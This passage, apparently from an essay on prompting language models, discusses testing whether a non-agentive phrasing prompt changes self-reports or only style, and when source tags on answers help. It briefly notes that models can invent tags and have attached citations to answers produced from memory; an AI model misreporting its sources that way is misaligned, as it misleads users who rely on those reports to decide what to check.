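The main objection to non-agentive phrasing is that it may only disguise a claim about the model. "A preference emerged for the shorter version" avoids every forbidden verb but still attributes a preference to the model. A simple check is to put "I" back into the sentence. If "I preferred the shorter version" means the same thing, the rewording did not remove the claim. "Clause 7 conflicts with clause 12" has no equivalent first-person version because it is about the contract. The prompt therefore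 works best when it leads the model to replace a statement about itself with one about the evidence.

Even then, the prompt may change only the style. Researchers could follow each answer with a direct question, such as "Did you want to protect the tenant?" If the model answers yes as often with the prompt as without it, the prompt has changed the wording of its self-reports but not its answers to direct questions. That may be enough for a company that wants its product to sound less like a person, but it does not make the self-reports more accurate.

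The prompt also needs to be compared with a simpler instruction, such as "Do not mention yourself unless the user asks," given to a control group. Raters would score both groups' answers for agency and experience separately. If the short instruction lowers both scores as much as the full prompt does, there is no reason to list forbidden verbs.

### When to use them and when to stop

Source tags are most useful when an answer draws on both a long document and general knowledge, and mistakes have serious consequences, as in a contract review. They add little when the user has supplied no document, since nearly every fact will be tagged RECALLED, or when the answer is quicker to check than to tag.

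A tag is a self-report, and a model can invent it as easily as any other. For example, models have attached citations to answers they produced from memory. An organization that relies on tags should edit the documents behind a sample of answers, check whether the answers change as the tags imply, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model. An individual user can run a smaller test by changing one figure in a contract. When software can assign the tags, this is usually better than asking the model for them.

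Tags can also become routine for both the model and the reader. If nine claims in ten end in PROMPT, readers will soon skip the tag, as they seem to do with habitual hedges in Japanese. One remedy is to tag only the claims that are not based on the document, much as INDRA does. The placebo markers described earlier would show whether the meaning of the tags makes any difference to the model.

A user should drop the tags if PROMPT appears about as often on answers that ignore an edit to the prompt as on answers that follow it, unless accuracy differs enough between tags to help the user decide which answers to check. The user should also drop them if the answers get worse. A company should drop the non-agentive prompt if readers attribute more feeling to the chatbot than they did before, or if they can no longer tell from its messages what it has done.
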